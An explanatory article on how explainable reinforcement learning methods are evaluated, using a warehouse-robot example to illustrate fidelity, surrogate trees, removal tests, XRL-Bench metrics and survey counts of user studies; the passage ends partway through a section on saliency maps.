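# How explainable reinforcement learning is evaluated, and why comprehensibility is rarely measured

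## Reinforcement learning agents, their explanations and the measures of quality

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research that tries to make the behaviour of agents trained by trial and error understandable to people. Such agents have beaten professional players at board and video games, and engineers would like to use them for driving, robotics and running power grids. Most of them run on deep neural networks, whose decisions nobody can trace through the individual parameters. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field's growth to an explainable AI project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They also argue that the field is needed because people who do not understand how an agent works can hardly tell when to step in or whether to rely on it.

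*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews more than 250 papers, but researchers still do not agree on what makes an explanation good. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found no standard criteria for defining or evaluating explainability. Towers (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, reports the same of explainable AI as a whole.

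### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a warehouse to a drop-off point and must keep its battery charged. Its state at each time step consists of its position, the number of moves left in its battery, and whether it is carrying a parcel. The robot then takes an action. In a long aisle that runs from west to east, it can only move west or east. After each action it receives a number called the reward. The engineers have set this at +10 for a delivery and −50 for a battery that runs flat in the aisle, because a member of staff then has to fetch the robot. All other steps have a reward of 0. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule over many attempts to maximize the total reward.

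Early rewards usually count for more than late ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward a little for every step of delay. The action value, or Q-value, of an action a in a state s is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes a now and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, and E is the average over random outcomes. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value that any policy could reach.

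The robot is now in the aisle with a parcel and 12 moves left in its battery. The drop-off is 8 moves east, the charger is 5 moves west, and charging takes 3 steps. The discount factor γ is 0.95, and we assume the robot acts sensibly after its first move. We count rewards until the robot has delivered this parcel and returned to the charger, or until its battery runs flat, whether before or after the delivery. If the robot first moves west, it charges and then delivers on its 21st step, so Q(s, west) is 10 × 0.95²⁰, or 3.58. If it first moves east, it can still turn round on the next step, which delays the delivery by two steps and makes Q(s, east) 3.24.

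Three moves further east, the battery has 9 moves left and the charger is 8 moves away, so the robot cannot get back if it moves east again. Moving west still has a value of about 3, but moving east has a value of about −25, because delivering the parcel adds 8 and running out of battery on the way back from the drop-off subtracts 33.

In the first of these two positions, the well-trained robot turns west. A worker in the aisle sees it drive away from its parcel's destination and may well think the robot is broken.

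### Four explanations of one move

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that mattered to a decision. If the robot works from an overhead image with a battery gauge in one corner, the map might show a bright patch over the gauge, another over the charger, and almost nothing over the parcel. Greydanus and colleagues, whose method Milani and colleagues describe, make such maps by blurring one area of the image at a time and measuring how much the policy changes. The viewer still has to work out why those areas mattered. A bright patch over the gauge fits "the battery is too low for the trip", but it fits several wrong explanations equally well, so critics call the conclusions people draw from saliency maps highly subjective.

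A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The robot's tree could be short: if the battery has fewer than 16 moves left, go to the charger; otherwise, if there is a parcel on board, go to the drop-off; otherwise, fetch the next parcel. Some researchers train an agent whose policy is itself a tree. Others keep the neural network and train a surrogate policy, a simpler model that imitates the agent and that people see in its place. A surrogate can be wrong about the agent. Suppose the robot described above is carrying a parcel and has 15 moves left, with the drop-off one move away and the charger 13 moves from there. The robot would deliver the parcel and reach the charger with one move to spare, but according to the tree it would go straight to the charger.

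The third kind of explanation is a sentence, such as "The robot is going to the charger because its battery would not last to the drop-off and back." Software can fill in a fixed template, which tends to be clear but rigid, or generate free text. Some text generators learn from explanations that people wrote for an agent's actions. Milani and colleagues call the results rationalisations and warn against them, because a plausible sentence may raise people's trust even if it has no connection with the computation that produced the action.

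A short video summary shows clips of the agent at work. Amir and Amir's method, described in the same survey, ranks states by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values and builds the summary from the states with the widest gaps, avoiding near-duplicates. In the warehouse, the gap is 0.34 where the robot turned west and about 28 three moves later, so the summary would show robots at the point of no return and leave out the turn that puzzled the worker. Such summaries lean towards extreme moments. One of Towers's video explanations instead searches a store of the agent's past behaviour for situations like the present one and plays what came next. This looks like a better fit for the worker's question, since the clips would show other robots with parcels and low batteries going off to charge and coming back.

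Another form of explanation, reward decomposition, splits a Q-value into its sources, as in the sum above, where 8 came from the parcel and −33 from the battery. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different action, for example that the robot would have gone east with 22 moves in the battery. Some methods point to the training experiences that shaped a decision. Milani and colleagues sort all of these by the part of the agent they explain, which can be the immediate context of one action, the influence of training and of the environment, or long-run behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) instead divides the techniques into feature, state, dataset and model levels. The sorting matters for evaluation mainly because the forms are so different. A tree can drive the robot but a saliency map cannot, so some scores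 make sense for only some forms.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

Many XRL methods come from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. For example, a classifier that reads postcodes is trained on photographs of addresses, each labelled with the correct postcode. To apply these methods to reinforcement learning, researchers treat the state as the input and the action as the category.

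The fit is loose because nobody gives the robot a list of states with the correct move beside each one. The engineers fixed only the rewards, and a reward may arrive twenty steps after the move that made it possible. At the worker's end of the aisle, east and west differ by a third of a point, and it would be odd to call the worse move a mistake in the way that a misread postcode is. (This difference can be calculated because the warehouse has one aisle. In a realistic problem, researchers don't know the true Q-values and have only the agent's own estimates.) When researchers train a surrogate tree, the "right answers" are whatever the agent did, good or bad. Similarly, when they ask participants for the robot's next move, they can mark the answers only against the agent's actual behaviour, so a participant who names a better move gets no credit.

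Agents also make choices in long sequences. The turn to the west, for example, makes sense only as the first of 21 steps. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that explaining a single decision by its input features does not suit a sequence of decisions. They proposed a graph of grouped states that shows each decision together with the transitions likely to follow. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone who studied them one by one would need hundreds of explanations and might still miss the larger plan.

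### Seven qualities of an explanation

Seven terms cover most of what researchers try to measure. The definitions of fidelity, performance, relevancy and cognitive load below follow the 2022 preprint of a survey by Milani and colleagues. Gyevnar and Towers take their terminology from the journal version, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Milani, Topin and colleagues. Gyevnar and Towers also use comprehensibility and preferability, and define actionability themselves.

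| Quality | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How closely an explanation matches what the agent actually computes or does | The tree turns west where the agent turns west |
| Performance | The reward or score that the agent, or its surrogate policy, earns on the task | Deliveries and flat batteries when the tree drives the robot |
| Relevancy | Whether the explanation gives insight to a particular audience in a particular domain | Battery thresholds for a maintenance engineer, the next turn for a worker in the aisle |
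| Cognitive load | The mental effort that the explanation demands | Three rules to read, or three thousand |
| Comprehensibility | Whether people understand the explanation | A worker can follow the tree to its answer |
| Preferability | Whether people favour one explanation over another | Workers choose the sentence over the saliency map |
| Actionability | Whether the explanation changes what people do or enables them to do something | The worker leaves the robot alone instead of pressing its stop button |

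An explanation can easily have some of these qualities and lack others. Suppose the sentence had been "The robot is going to the charger because something is blocking the aisle to the east", when the aisle was clear. Everyone would understand it without effort, but it would have no fidelity. A printout of every weight in the neural network would be faithful, but nobody could understand it.

The phrase "computes or does" in the table covers two kinds of fidelity. Qing and colleagues ask how accurately an explanation portrays the agent's behaviour. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that scores XRL methods by computation, sets a stricter standard: the explanation must match the real rationale behind a decision. A surrogate tree could agree with the robot on every move but compute those moves differently.

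Performance measures how well an agent does its task, so it is not strictly a quality of the explanation. Researchers report it to show that making the agent easier to explain did not make it worse at that task. This section includes performance because Gyevnar and Towers name it and fidelity as the two measures that XRL researchers overwhelmingly prefer.

Comprehensibility and cognitive load are closely related. According to Milani and colleagues, measuring comprehensibility shows whether people can understand an explanation at all, while measuring cognitive load shows how hard they find it to understand. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), a paper on evaluating explainable AI generally, notes that a compact explanation takes less mental work but is not necessarily easy to understand. For example, "Q(s, west) > Q(s, east)" is compact but may mean nothing to a reader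 who doesn't know the notation.

Actionability has two similar but distinct definitions. Gyevnar and Towers define it as the ability of an explanation to affect or change human behaviour. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* defines it as whether the explanation helps people decide what to do next in pursuit of their own goal. An explanation that persuades the worker to press the stop button for no good reason meets only the first definition. Evaluations that use the first definition therefore need a scored task to detect when an explanation changes behaviour for the worse.

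### Two words with more than one meaning

Of the two terms, "objective" is the easier to misread, because papers define it differently. Xiong and colleagues call an evaluation objective when it is independent of human assessment. Like Qing and colleagues, they classify everything that involves people as subjective, including tests in which participants predict the agent's decision and researchers count the correct predictions. Gyevnar and Towers call a measure objective when it rests on people's observable behaviour and subjective when it rests on what people report about themselves, so they would classify the same prediction tests as objective.

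Both camps want more objective evaluation, but they give nearly opposite advice. Xiong and colleagues worry that results depend on the skill of the testers, that studies with people take time and money, and that human judges reward persuasive explanations over accurate ones, so they favour computational evaluation. Gyevnar and Towers worry that reports of confidence or understanding reveal only opinions, so they favour testing people on tasks. The worry about persuasion is a good argument against asking people whether they like an explanation, but a much weaker one against a prediction test, where a persuasive but false account of the robot should lead participants to wrong answers.

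"Comprehensibility" is used in at least three ways. Gyevnar and Towers list it among self-reported measures, where participants say how well they understood. Other definitions treat understanding as an ability. Qing and colleagues cite one that defines explainability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's result, and Towers adopts one that also ends with users predicting behaviour. Simulatability is the narrower term for whether a person can work out the agent's action from the state and the explanation. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), a paper on image classifiers, measures comprehensibility without participants, by the distance between the picture offered as an explanation and the original input. Pictures closer to the original count as more comprehensible, although the paper concedes that the unaltered input would be easy to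 understand and would reveal nothing about the model.

Even tested comprehension overlaps with other qualities. Towers had participants choose an agent's goal from a list after seeing an explanation. He calls this goal identification task an objective measure of actionability, but reports the results under the heading of user comprehension. Both names are defensible, because working out an agent's goal is part of understanding the agent and also a step in debugging it.

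It is safer to sort measures into three kinds by where their scores come from. A computed measure needs no human participants. An example is the share of states in which the tree and the robot choose the same move. The other two kinds need a user study, an evaluation in which human participants see the explanations. In a rating, participants report their own understanding, confidence, satisfaction, trust or preference, usually on a scale. A behavioural measure scores what participants do, such as how many moves they predict correctly, how many faults they find or how long they take. Comprehensibility is "rated" when participants say that they understand and "tested" when they must answer questions that have correct answers.

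The three kinds of score can differ widely for the false sentence about the blocked aisle. Workers might well rate it as clear and satisfying. A computed check would expose it, because adding or removing an obstacle in the robot's input would not change the turn to the west. A behavioural measure would expose it only if the test included suitable questions. Workers who believed the sentence would answer incorrectly when the battery was low and the aisle was clear, but they would answer every question correctly if the test covered only cases with a low battery and an obstacle.

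## Counts from surveys of what published papers report

Surveys of XRL show only roughly how often researchers check comprehension. Their most useful number is the share of papers that include any user study. This is an upper bound on the share that measure comprehension, because both ratings and tests of whether people understand an explanation require participants.

### About one paper in four

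The clearest count comes from the 2022 preprint by Milani and colleagues, in which 12 of 49 sampled papers (24%) include a user study. They drew the sample, which they call representative, from 92 published papers whose authors name explainability or interpretability as a goal. They excluded papers that explain only the environment and papers on multi-agent techniques.

They cite this number because two of the qualities they care about, relevancy and cognitive load, can't be properly evaluated without participants. They do not list what the twelve studies measured, but they complain that some studies give an incomplete picture, since showing that people believe an explanation is useful does not establish that it is useful or that it is accurate about the agent.

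Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed a smaller and older set of papers. They searched four digital libraries for "reinforcement learning" combined with ten other terms, such as "explainable", "black box" and "human in the loop". The search returned 520 papers, or 404 without duplicates. They kept 69 after screening titles and abstracts, and 20 after reading those in full, because many of the 69 mentioned reinforcement learning only in passing or explained some other kind of AI. They found five more by following up references. All 25 papers date from 2017 to 2019, and Wells and Bednarz name a lack of user studies as a particular limitation of the work.

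In at least seven of the 25 papers (28%), researchers presented something to participants and recorded the result. This is a rough count based on Wells and Bednarz's descriptions of the individual papers. The table sorts the details they give for each of the seven. A dash means only that they mention nothing of that kind.

| Agent in the study | Behavioural measure | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Robot scouting for a human team in a simulated mission | Performance on the mission | Trust |
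| Assistant in a Sudoku-style game | – | Helpfulness, usefulness, intelligence |
| Simulated driver | Choosing the route the driver would most likely take | – |
| Player of the game *Frogger* | – | Confidence, human-likeness, justification, understandability |
| Atari players, shown with saliency maps | Spotting agents that had fitted their training too closely | – |
| Pac-Man player, shown with maps of important objects | Predicting the next action | – |
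| *StarCraft II* player | Predicting the next action | Satisfaction, trust |

An eighth paper presents a visual tool for inspecting a game-playing agent. The only people who had tried it were deep-learning experts who had helped build it.

The largest collection is Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its title with the preprint by Milani and colleagues. Saulières started from 12 earlier surveys, added XRL papers that the papers in those surveys cite, and searched Google Scholar. Any paper that proposed or used an XRL method qualified, regardless of its citation count, up to a cutoff in 2024. In one version of the survey, 55 of 238 XRL papers (23%) include a user study. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final text in October 2026, so the figure may have changed.

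Most of these surveys were written to classify methods, and they report on evaluation only as a by-product. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) is another example. According to its abstract, it covers ten earlier reviews and 189 studies from the previous five years, and aims to organise those studies into a new taxonomy.

Dorsch and Moll (2025) instead emphasise human-centred evaluation in their review of literature from 2017 to 2025. They found two main strategies of explanation. Constructive methods give an explicit explanation, such as the sentence about the warehouse robot's battery. Supportive methods give visual or textual cues, such as a saliency map, and leave users to infer the reasoning. Because users of a supportive method do the last and hardest part of the explaining themselves, a study without participants has not evaluated the complete explanation.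 A survey that counted user studies separately for each strategy, rather than only in total, could show whether researchers run them for supportive methods, where they are needed most.

Reviews of explainable AI in general found similar gaps. Wells and Bednarz cite Miller and colleagues' review of 23 articles, which found that experiments on human behaviour were rare. A 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the work relied on anecdotal evidence, which usually means a few examples that look convincing. That third is not comparable with the 24% for XRL, because a paper that computes a fidelity score and has no participants would fall into neither group.

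### What papers without participants offer

Gyevnar and Towers report an overwhelming preference for fidelity and performance but give no count. Two of the papers in Wells and Bednarz's review illustrate this preference. In the first, Verma and colleagues trained a neural network to drive in a racing game and searched for a short program to imitate it. When they compared how the two drove, the program steered more smoothly but took longer to complete a lap. They called the program "human readable source code", but when Wells and Bednarz wrote their review, nobody had tested how well people could understand it or whether it helped them find bugs.

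In the second, Yang and colleagues built an agent that highlights the regions of an Atari screen that matter to its decisions. It scored higher than the best existing agents. They also left the question of whether the highlights help non-experts to later work.

Papers such as Verma's make up a large part of the field. Saulières lists just under 70 works in which the explanation is itself a policy, in the form of a tree, a set of rules, a graph, an equation or a program. Researchers can run most of these policies on the original task and report the reward, using the same software they used to train the agent. So a high share of papers reporting performance partly reflects which methods people have invented, and doesn't necessarily mean that each researcher considered a user study and decided against it.

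Other papers have no participants and little scoring. Qing and colleagues observe that many researchers use a description to support the claim that their method is explainable, and they class such descriptions as an informal, subjective metric. Saliency maps are a common case. According to Milani and colleagues, most claims made with these maps come from researchers who either look at the map and then propose a reason for the agent's behaviour, or start with a proposed reason and use the map to check it. In the warehouse, the engineers would look at the bright patch over the battery gauge and write that the robot turned back because its battery was low. They may be right, but they already know how the robot works, so their success in reading the map is poor evidence that a worker in the aisle could do the same.

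### Two denominators

Gyevnar and Towers also write that researchers who involve human participants commonly favour self-reported measures, such as comprehensibility and preferability. This seems to conflict with the idea that researchers rarely measure comprehensibility.

The two statements have different denominators. The first is about all XRL papers, and the second is about the papers that have a user study. A simple product connects them:

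share of all papers that rate comprehensibility = share with a user study × share of those that rate comprehensibility

Of the 49 papers in the sample, 12 included a user study, but it is unknown how many of those studies used ratings or tests of comprehension. If, for illustration, nine of them asked participants how well they understood and the other three tested their understanding, ratings would appear in 75% of the user studies but only 18% of the papers, and tests in 25% of the user studies but only 6% of the papers. Even if all twelve studies had included a rating, ratings would appear in only 24% of the papers.

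The product also shows why it matters to distinguish "rated" from "tested" comprehension. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports that only a few papers, though a growing number, ask users questions that have correct answers. If that is right, tested comprehension is a small share of an already small share. A reader told that "comprehensibility is the usual measure in user studies" could easily assume that such tests are common.

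The evidence for the second claim is thin, however. Gyevnar and Towers support it with a set of metrics by Hoffman and colleagues and a survey by Mohseni and colleagues, but both are about explainable AI in general. The seven studies in the table above do not fit the claim well either. Five have a behavioural measure and four have a rating, including two that have both. In three studies, participants had to predict what the agent would do, but only the *Frogger* study clearly had them rate how understandable an explanation was.

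Seven studies, all from before 2020, are too few to overturn the judgement of two researchers who know the field. Wells and Bednarz may also have been more inclined to mention a prediction test than a questionnaire when they had a sentence or two for each paper. Still, the claim that ratings dominate XRL user studies is currently an expert impression, and it would be wrong to quote it as the result of a count.

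### How much weight the counts can bear

A sample of 49 papers is small. If Milani and colleagues had drawn it at random from a very large literature, the 95% confidence interval around 12 out of 49 would be about 15% to 38%. If they had drawn it at random from their own 92 candidates, the interval for all 92 would be narrower, roughly 16% to 33%, because the sample contains more than half of them.

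They did not draw the sample at random, so neither interval strictly applies. Without any assumption about how they chose the 49 papers, very little can be inferred about the other 43. The share among the candidates would be 13% if none of the 43 has a user study and 60% if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to say even whether the sample's share is too high or too low. Authors who want to represent every branch of a taxonomy will include more papers from small branches than random selection would. This would raise the share if researchers in those branches run user studies more often than others do, and lower it if they run them less often.

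The three shares of 28%, 24% and 23% are close together, but they come from overlapping samples. For example, the surveys by Wells and Bednarz and by Milani and colleagues both include the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues and the Pac-Man study in the table. Saulières's 12 starting points include the review by Wells and Bednarz and the journal version of the survey by Milani and colleagues. The overlap alone can't explain why the 24% and 23% shares agree, though. Even if all 49 papers behind the 24% share were among Saulières's 238, and both surveys classified them in the same way, the remaining 189 papers would contain 43 user studies, which is still 23%. (That Bekkemoen also reviewed 189 studies is a coincidence.)

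The share of papers with a user study also depends on a survey's inclusion criteria. Wells and Bednarz used "human in the loop" as a search term, which probably brought in papers that already involved people. Saulières's criteria have the opposite effect. Of the 20 works the survey lists on hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses between several low-level ones, only 12 focus on interpretability. Researchers originally developed the approach to improve agents' performance, and nobody would expect a paper with that aim to test an explanation on people. Leaving such papers out would raise the share with a user study without any change in what researchers do.

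Surveyors can also differ on what counts as a user study. The *StarCraft II* study had 120 participants, while the visual inspection tool was tested with a few experts who had worked on its design. Some surveyors would count both and others only the first, and a yes-or-no column treats large and small experiments as equal. Such a column also doesn't show where the studies took place. In Wells and Bednarz's set, 16 of the 25 papers used video games, and only six tried a method in more than one situation, always within the same domain. Finding user studies in a quarter of papers therefore doesn't mean that a quarter have evidence about the people who would use, for example, a warehouse robot.

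Reviewers also make mistakes when they classify papers. Wells and Bednarz count five papers on query-based explanations and one on verification in their text, but their table lists four and two. The publication types they report add up to 24 papers instead of 25. None of these errors affects their conclusions, but in a sample of 49, a disagreement over three papers could move the share of user studies from 24% to 18% or 31%.

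The usual safeguard is double coding, where two people classify every paper independently and then report how well they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading when most papers fall into one class, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose each coder finds 12 user studies among the 49 papers, but only ten are the same. They agree on 45 papers, or 92%, and would agree on 63% by chance, so κ is 0.78. This is respectable, but they still disagree on four papers. Milani and colleagues report no such check, and Saulières and Bekkemoen each wrote their surveys alone. Deciding whether a paper has participants is fairly easy, so double coding may not change that count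 much. It would matter more for deciding whether a question tested comprehension or only asked about it, because the field's terminology is so unsettled.

The samples' dates are also a weakness. The papers Wells and Bednarz surveyed end in 2019, Milani and colleagues could include nothing after early 2022, and Saulières stopped at 2024. If tests with correct answers are becoming more common, these samples would include only papers from the start of the change. None of the three shares separates early papers from late ones, so they can't confirm or rule out a trend.

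A better tally would cover recent papers and record each measure separately, such as fidelity, performance, rated comprehension, tested comprehension and preference. For papers with participants, it would also record how many people took part and whether they resembled the intended users. Readers could then use it to calculate the share of all papers and the share of user studies that used each measure, and to check Gyevnar and Towers's claim about ratings directly.

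## Measures computed without participants

About three quarters of XRL papers have no user study, so any scores they report are computed by software. Apart from the agent's reward, the usual score is fidelity. Fidelity scores can expose errors that people would never notice, but they don't measure whether people understand the explanation. Some researchers also compute proxies for comprehension, such as tree depth or program length, but the evidence that these proxies reflect comprehension is weak.

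### Comparing a surrogate with its agent

To score a surrogate policy, researchers let the trained agent work and record each state it visits and the action it takes there. They fit the surrogate to these records, give it a further set of recorded states, and count how often it picks the agent's action:

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

Here π is the agent's policy, π̂ is the surrogate, and s₁ to s_N are the test states. The bracket is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they differ. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded 1,000 episodes (complete attempts at the task) in each environment, then fitted trees and two kinds of regression to the visited states.

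A high percentage of agreement between a surrogate and an agent means little if the agent nearly always does the same thing. One agent that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout the recorded play, so a surrogate that returned that action for every screen would score 100%. In Xiong and colleagues' Flappy Bird data, the agent flaps about once for every ten times it does nothing. A surrogate that never flapped would agree with it in about 91% of states, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

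Counting matches doesn't work for continuous actions such as a steering angle or a motor force, because the surrogate will almost never produce exactly the agent's number. Researchers then measure a distance between the two policies, usually the mean squared error:

distance = (1/N) × Σ (π̂(sᵢ) − π(sᵢ))²

*ORCAID* (2026) approximates continuous policies with rules and evaluates the rules using this error, rescaled by the range of possible outputs so that readers can compare results across environments. For agents that give each action a probability, the total variation distance, ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π̂(a|s)|, measures how much the agent's and surrogate's probabilities differ. If the warehouse robot turned west with probability 0.51 and its surrogate with probability 0.99, both would favour the same action, but the distance would be 0.48 out of a possible 1.

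A surrogate whose actions are close to the original policy's on recorded states can still behave differently when it takes control. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree imitates a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. On recorded states, the tree's forces closely match the network's. When the tree controls the cart, however, it switches rapidly between a few fixed forces, and the pole swings about half a radian (nearly 30 degrees) to either side, whereas the network holds it almost upright.

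Part of the problem is which states the surrogate is trained on. One wrong move can take it into a state that the agent would never have visited, and the agent's recorded actions don't show how to recover. The usual remedy is DAgger, an algorithm that lets the surrogate act, looks up what the agent would have done in the states the surrogate reached, and adds those answers to the training data. The tree in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) was trained this way. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that surrogates trained with DAgger earned more reward on simple control tasks and simulated robots than surrogates trained only to copy recorded actions. For the same reason, a fidelity score should also cover states that the surrogate reaches by itself.

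### Five misses in a hundred states

A surrogate tree can have high overall fidelity but often be wrong in one kind of state. Suppose engineers sample 100 states from the warehouse robot's normal work, and the tree picks the robot's action in 95 of them, a fidelity of 95%. The battery is low in ten of the 100 states, and all five misses are among those ten. In each miss, the robot turns back towards the charger, but the tree predicts that it will continue east. The tree therefore matches the robot in all 90 ordinary states but in only half of the low-battery ones.

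Another tree could score the same 95% with five misses in ordinary states, where east and west have nearly the same value. To compare the two trees, we can borrow the gaps between Q-values from the aisle and assume that the gap is 0.34 in every ordinary state and 28 in every low-battery state. The misses of the tree that fails on low batteries then cost 140 points in total, and the other tree's cost 1.7. A weighted score makes the difference visible:

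weighted fidelity = Σ w(sᵢ) × 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)] / Σ w(sᵢ), where w(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The weights add up to 310.6, so the tree that fails on low batteries scores 55% and the other scores 99.5%. Some researchers already use such weights in training. In Q-DAgger, one of the algorithms that Kohler and colleagues ran, a state counts for more if the worst action there would lose a lot of reward. Anyone who has the weights for training could also report a weighted fidelity.

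Weighting can't help if the sample contains no dangerous states. This is more likely with a well-trained robot, because it turns back early, and a record of its normal work may include no states near the point of no return. Even if a tree matched the robot's choices in all 100 sampled states, a robot following the tree could still get stranded on a long trip.

Fidelity and performance are only loosely connected in published results. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a logistic regression reached 82.9% fidelity in Ms. Pac-Man but played badly. A decision tree for the game RoadRunner reached only 54.7% fidelity but played slightly better than the agent it imitated. A tree can play well despite low fidelity because many states in a game have several good moves, and choosing a different one from the agent counts as a miss.

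None of these measures depends on who will read the tree. A tree with three questions and a tree with 3,000 could both score 95%.

### Removing what an explanation marks as important

A saliency map picks no actions, so researchers use a removal test instead of counting matches. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, lets the agent carry on without them, and records the drop in reward. Since an agent may do worse without almost any input, the tester also needs to remove the same number of inputs at random:

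score = J(random inputs removed) − J(marked inputs removed)

J is the average total reward. If the explanation has identified inputs that matter, removing them lowers J much more than removing random inputs does, and the score is well above zero.

Explanations that mark important time steps need a slightly different test, in which the tester replaces the agent's action at each marked step with a random one. In the aisle, a random move would be wrong half the time. The robot would lose 0.17 points on average at the turn that puzzled the worker and about 14 points where the battery has nine moves left. An explanation that marked the puzzling turn would therefore score close to zero. The test measures how much reward depends on a step, which helps find dangerous moments but has little to do with which steps people need help to understand.

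Removing an input is also difficult because a neural network needs a number for every input. Testers often substitute zero. If they do this to the robot's battery reading when it has 12 moves left, the new reading means that the battery is empty. If the robot treats zero like any other low reading, it will still turn west, and the test will count the battery as irrelevant to the decision, even though the robot turned west only because its battery was low. The robot might also do something arbitrary, because it never had to move with an empty battery in training.

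Qian and colleagues warn about such unfamiliar inputs. In their own calculations, they average the policy's output over states that the agent visits and that match the inputs left visible. For the robot, this would mean replacing the battery reading with readings from other trips on which a robot stood at the same place with a parcel. Many of those robots would have had plenty of charge and gone east, so the average would correctly show that the battery mattered.

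### The five metrics of XRL-Bench

XRL-Bench, the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, applies removal tests and a stability test to methods that rank the inputs behind a single decision. Its tests measure changes in the action or the network's output instead of lost reward, which avoids replaying the task.

| Metric | What the tester changes | What the tester records | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
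| AIM | Sets the k most important inputs to a reference value such as zero | How often the action stays the same | Low |
| AUM | Sets the k least important inputs to the reference value | How often the action stays the same | High |
| PGI | Adds a little random noise to the k most important inputs | Average change in the output | High |
| PGU | Adds the same noise to the k least important inputs | Average change in the output | Low |
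| RIS | Makes a small change to the input as a whole | Largest relative change in the explanation | Low |

AIM, AUM, PGI and PGU measure fidelity. Xiong and colleagues compute each for every value of k (or only some values, for images) and use the area under the resulting curve. PGI and PGU are both the expected value of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where f is the agent's network, x is the original input and x′ is the noisy input. They differ only in which parts of the input receive the noise.

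RIS, short for relative input stability, compares the explanation e(x) with the explanations for nearby inputs:

RIS = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. An explanation that changes at random is useless, but a faithful explanation may change abruptly when the robot's decision does. Suppose the robot behaved exactly like the short tree that sends it to charge below 16 moves. When its reading falls from 16 to 15, a change of about 6%, a faithful method might raise the battery's importance from 0.2 to 0.8, a change of 300%. The ratio for that input is 48. A method that highlighted the battery gauge equally in every state would get zero, the best possible score. Stability is therefore worth reporting only alongside fidelity.

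Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods on four games whose states are lists of numbers, and five of the seven on two games whose states are images. One of the seven is their own TabularSHAP, which trains a large set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory, to divide credit for each of the trees' decisions among the inputs. It therefore explains the trees, which are a surrogate for the agent, and its explanations can be only as faithful to the agent as the trees are.

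Which method scores best depends heavily on the metric. On the four numerical games, TabularSHAP scores best in seven of eight comparisons that use the masking metrics, AIM and AUM, but in only one of eight that use the noise metrics, PGI and PGU. TabularLIME, which fits a simple model around each decision, scores best in four of the noise comparisons and none of the masking ones.

The contrast is sharpest in Cart Pole, another game about balancing a pole, where two tests of the same quality gave opposite results for the same agent. The game's state has only four numbers. When testers zeroed the inputs that TabularSHAP marked as important, the agent kept its action only 13% of the time, compared with 96% for the inputs marked unimportant. Both were the best scores of any method. But when testers added noise instead, disturbing the unimportant inputs changed the output more (0.522) than disturbing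 the important ones (0.452).

Xiong and colleagues blame the noise tests, arguing that noise has unpredictable effects near complicated decision boundaries. They may be right, but masking has problems too. In Cart Pole, zeros describe a centred cart with an upright pole at rest, so zeroing an input gives the agent a reading that indicates good balance. The two masking metrics are also the ones Xiong and colleagues devised themselves. They defined "most important" in two ways, by raw and by absolute value, and kept whichever result was better. This can help only methods that produce negative scores, and two of the seven, SARFA and perturbation saliency, never do.

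The methods rank differently again on stability. DeepSHAP, which works backwards through the neural network, is the most stable in three of the six games, integrated gradients in two and TabularSHAP in one. Choosing a method from this benchmark therefore requires first deciding which metric to trust.

The most persuasive evidence for TabularSHAP in the paper is an anecdote. Engineers at the games company NetEase wanted to know why a computer-controlled fighter kept attacking twice before using a special skill. TabularSHAP identified an input that marked the skill as unavailable, and the engineers traced this to a programming error. After they fixed it, the fighter learned the expected combination. One success without a comparison is weak evidence, but engineers do want explanations that help them find errors.

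### Saliency maps and the stories people tell about them

Removal tests check whether the marked inputs matter, but people who use saliency maps usually also say why those inputs matter. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested that further step in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Among 90 papers that cite common types of saliency map, they found 11 that made a total of 46 claims based on such maps. The researchers who made these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour in 40 of them, and backed only three of the 46 with further experiments.

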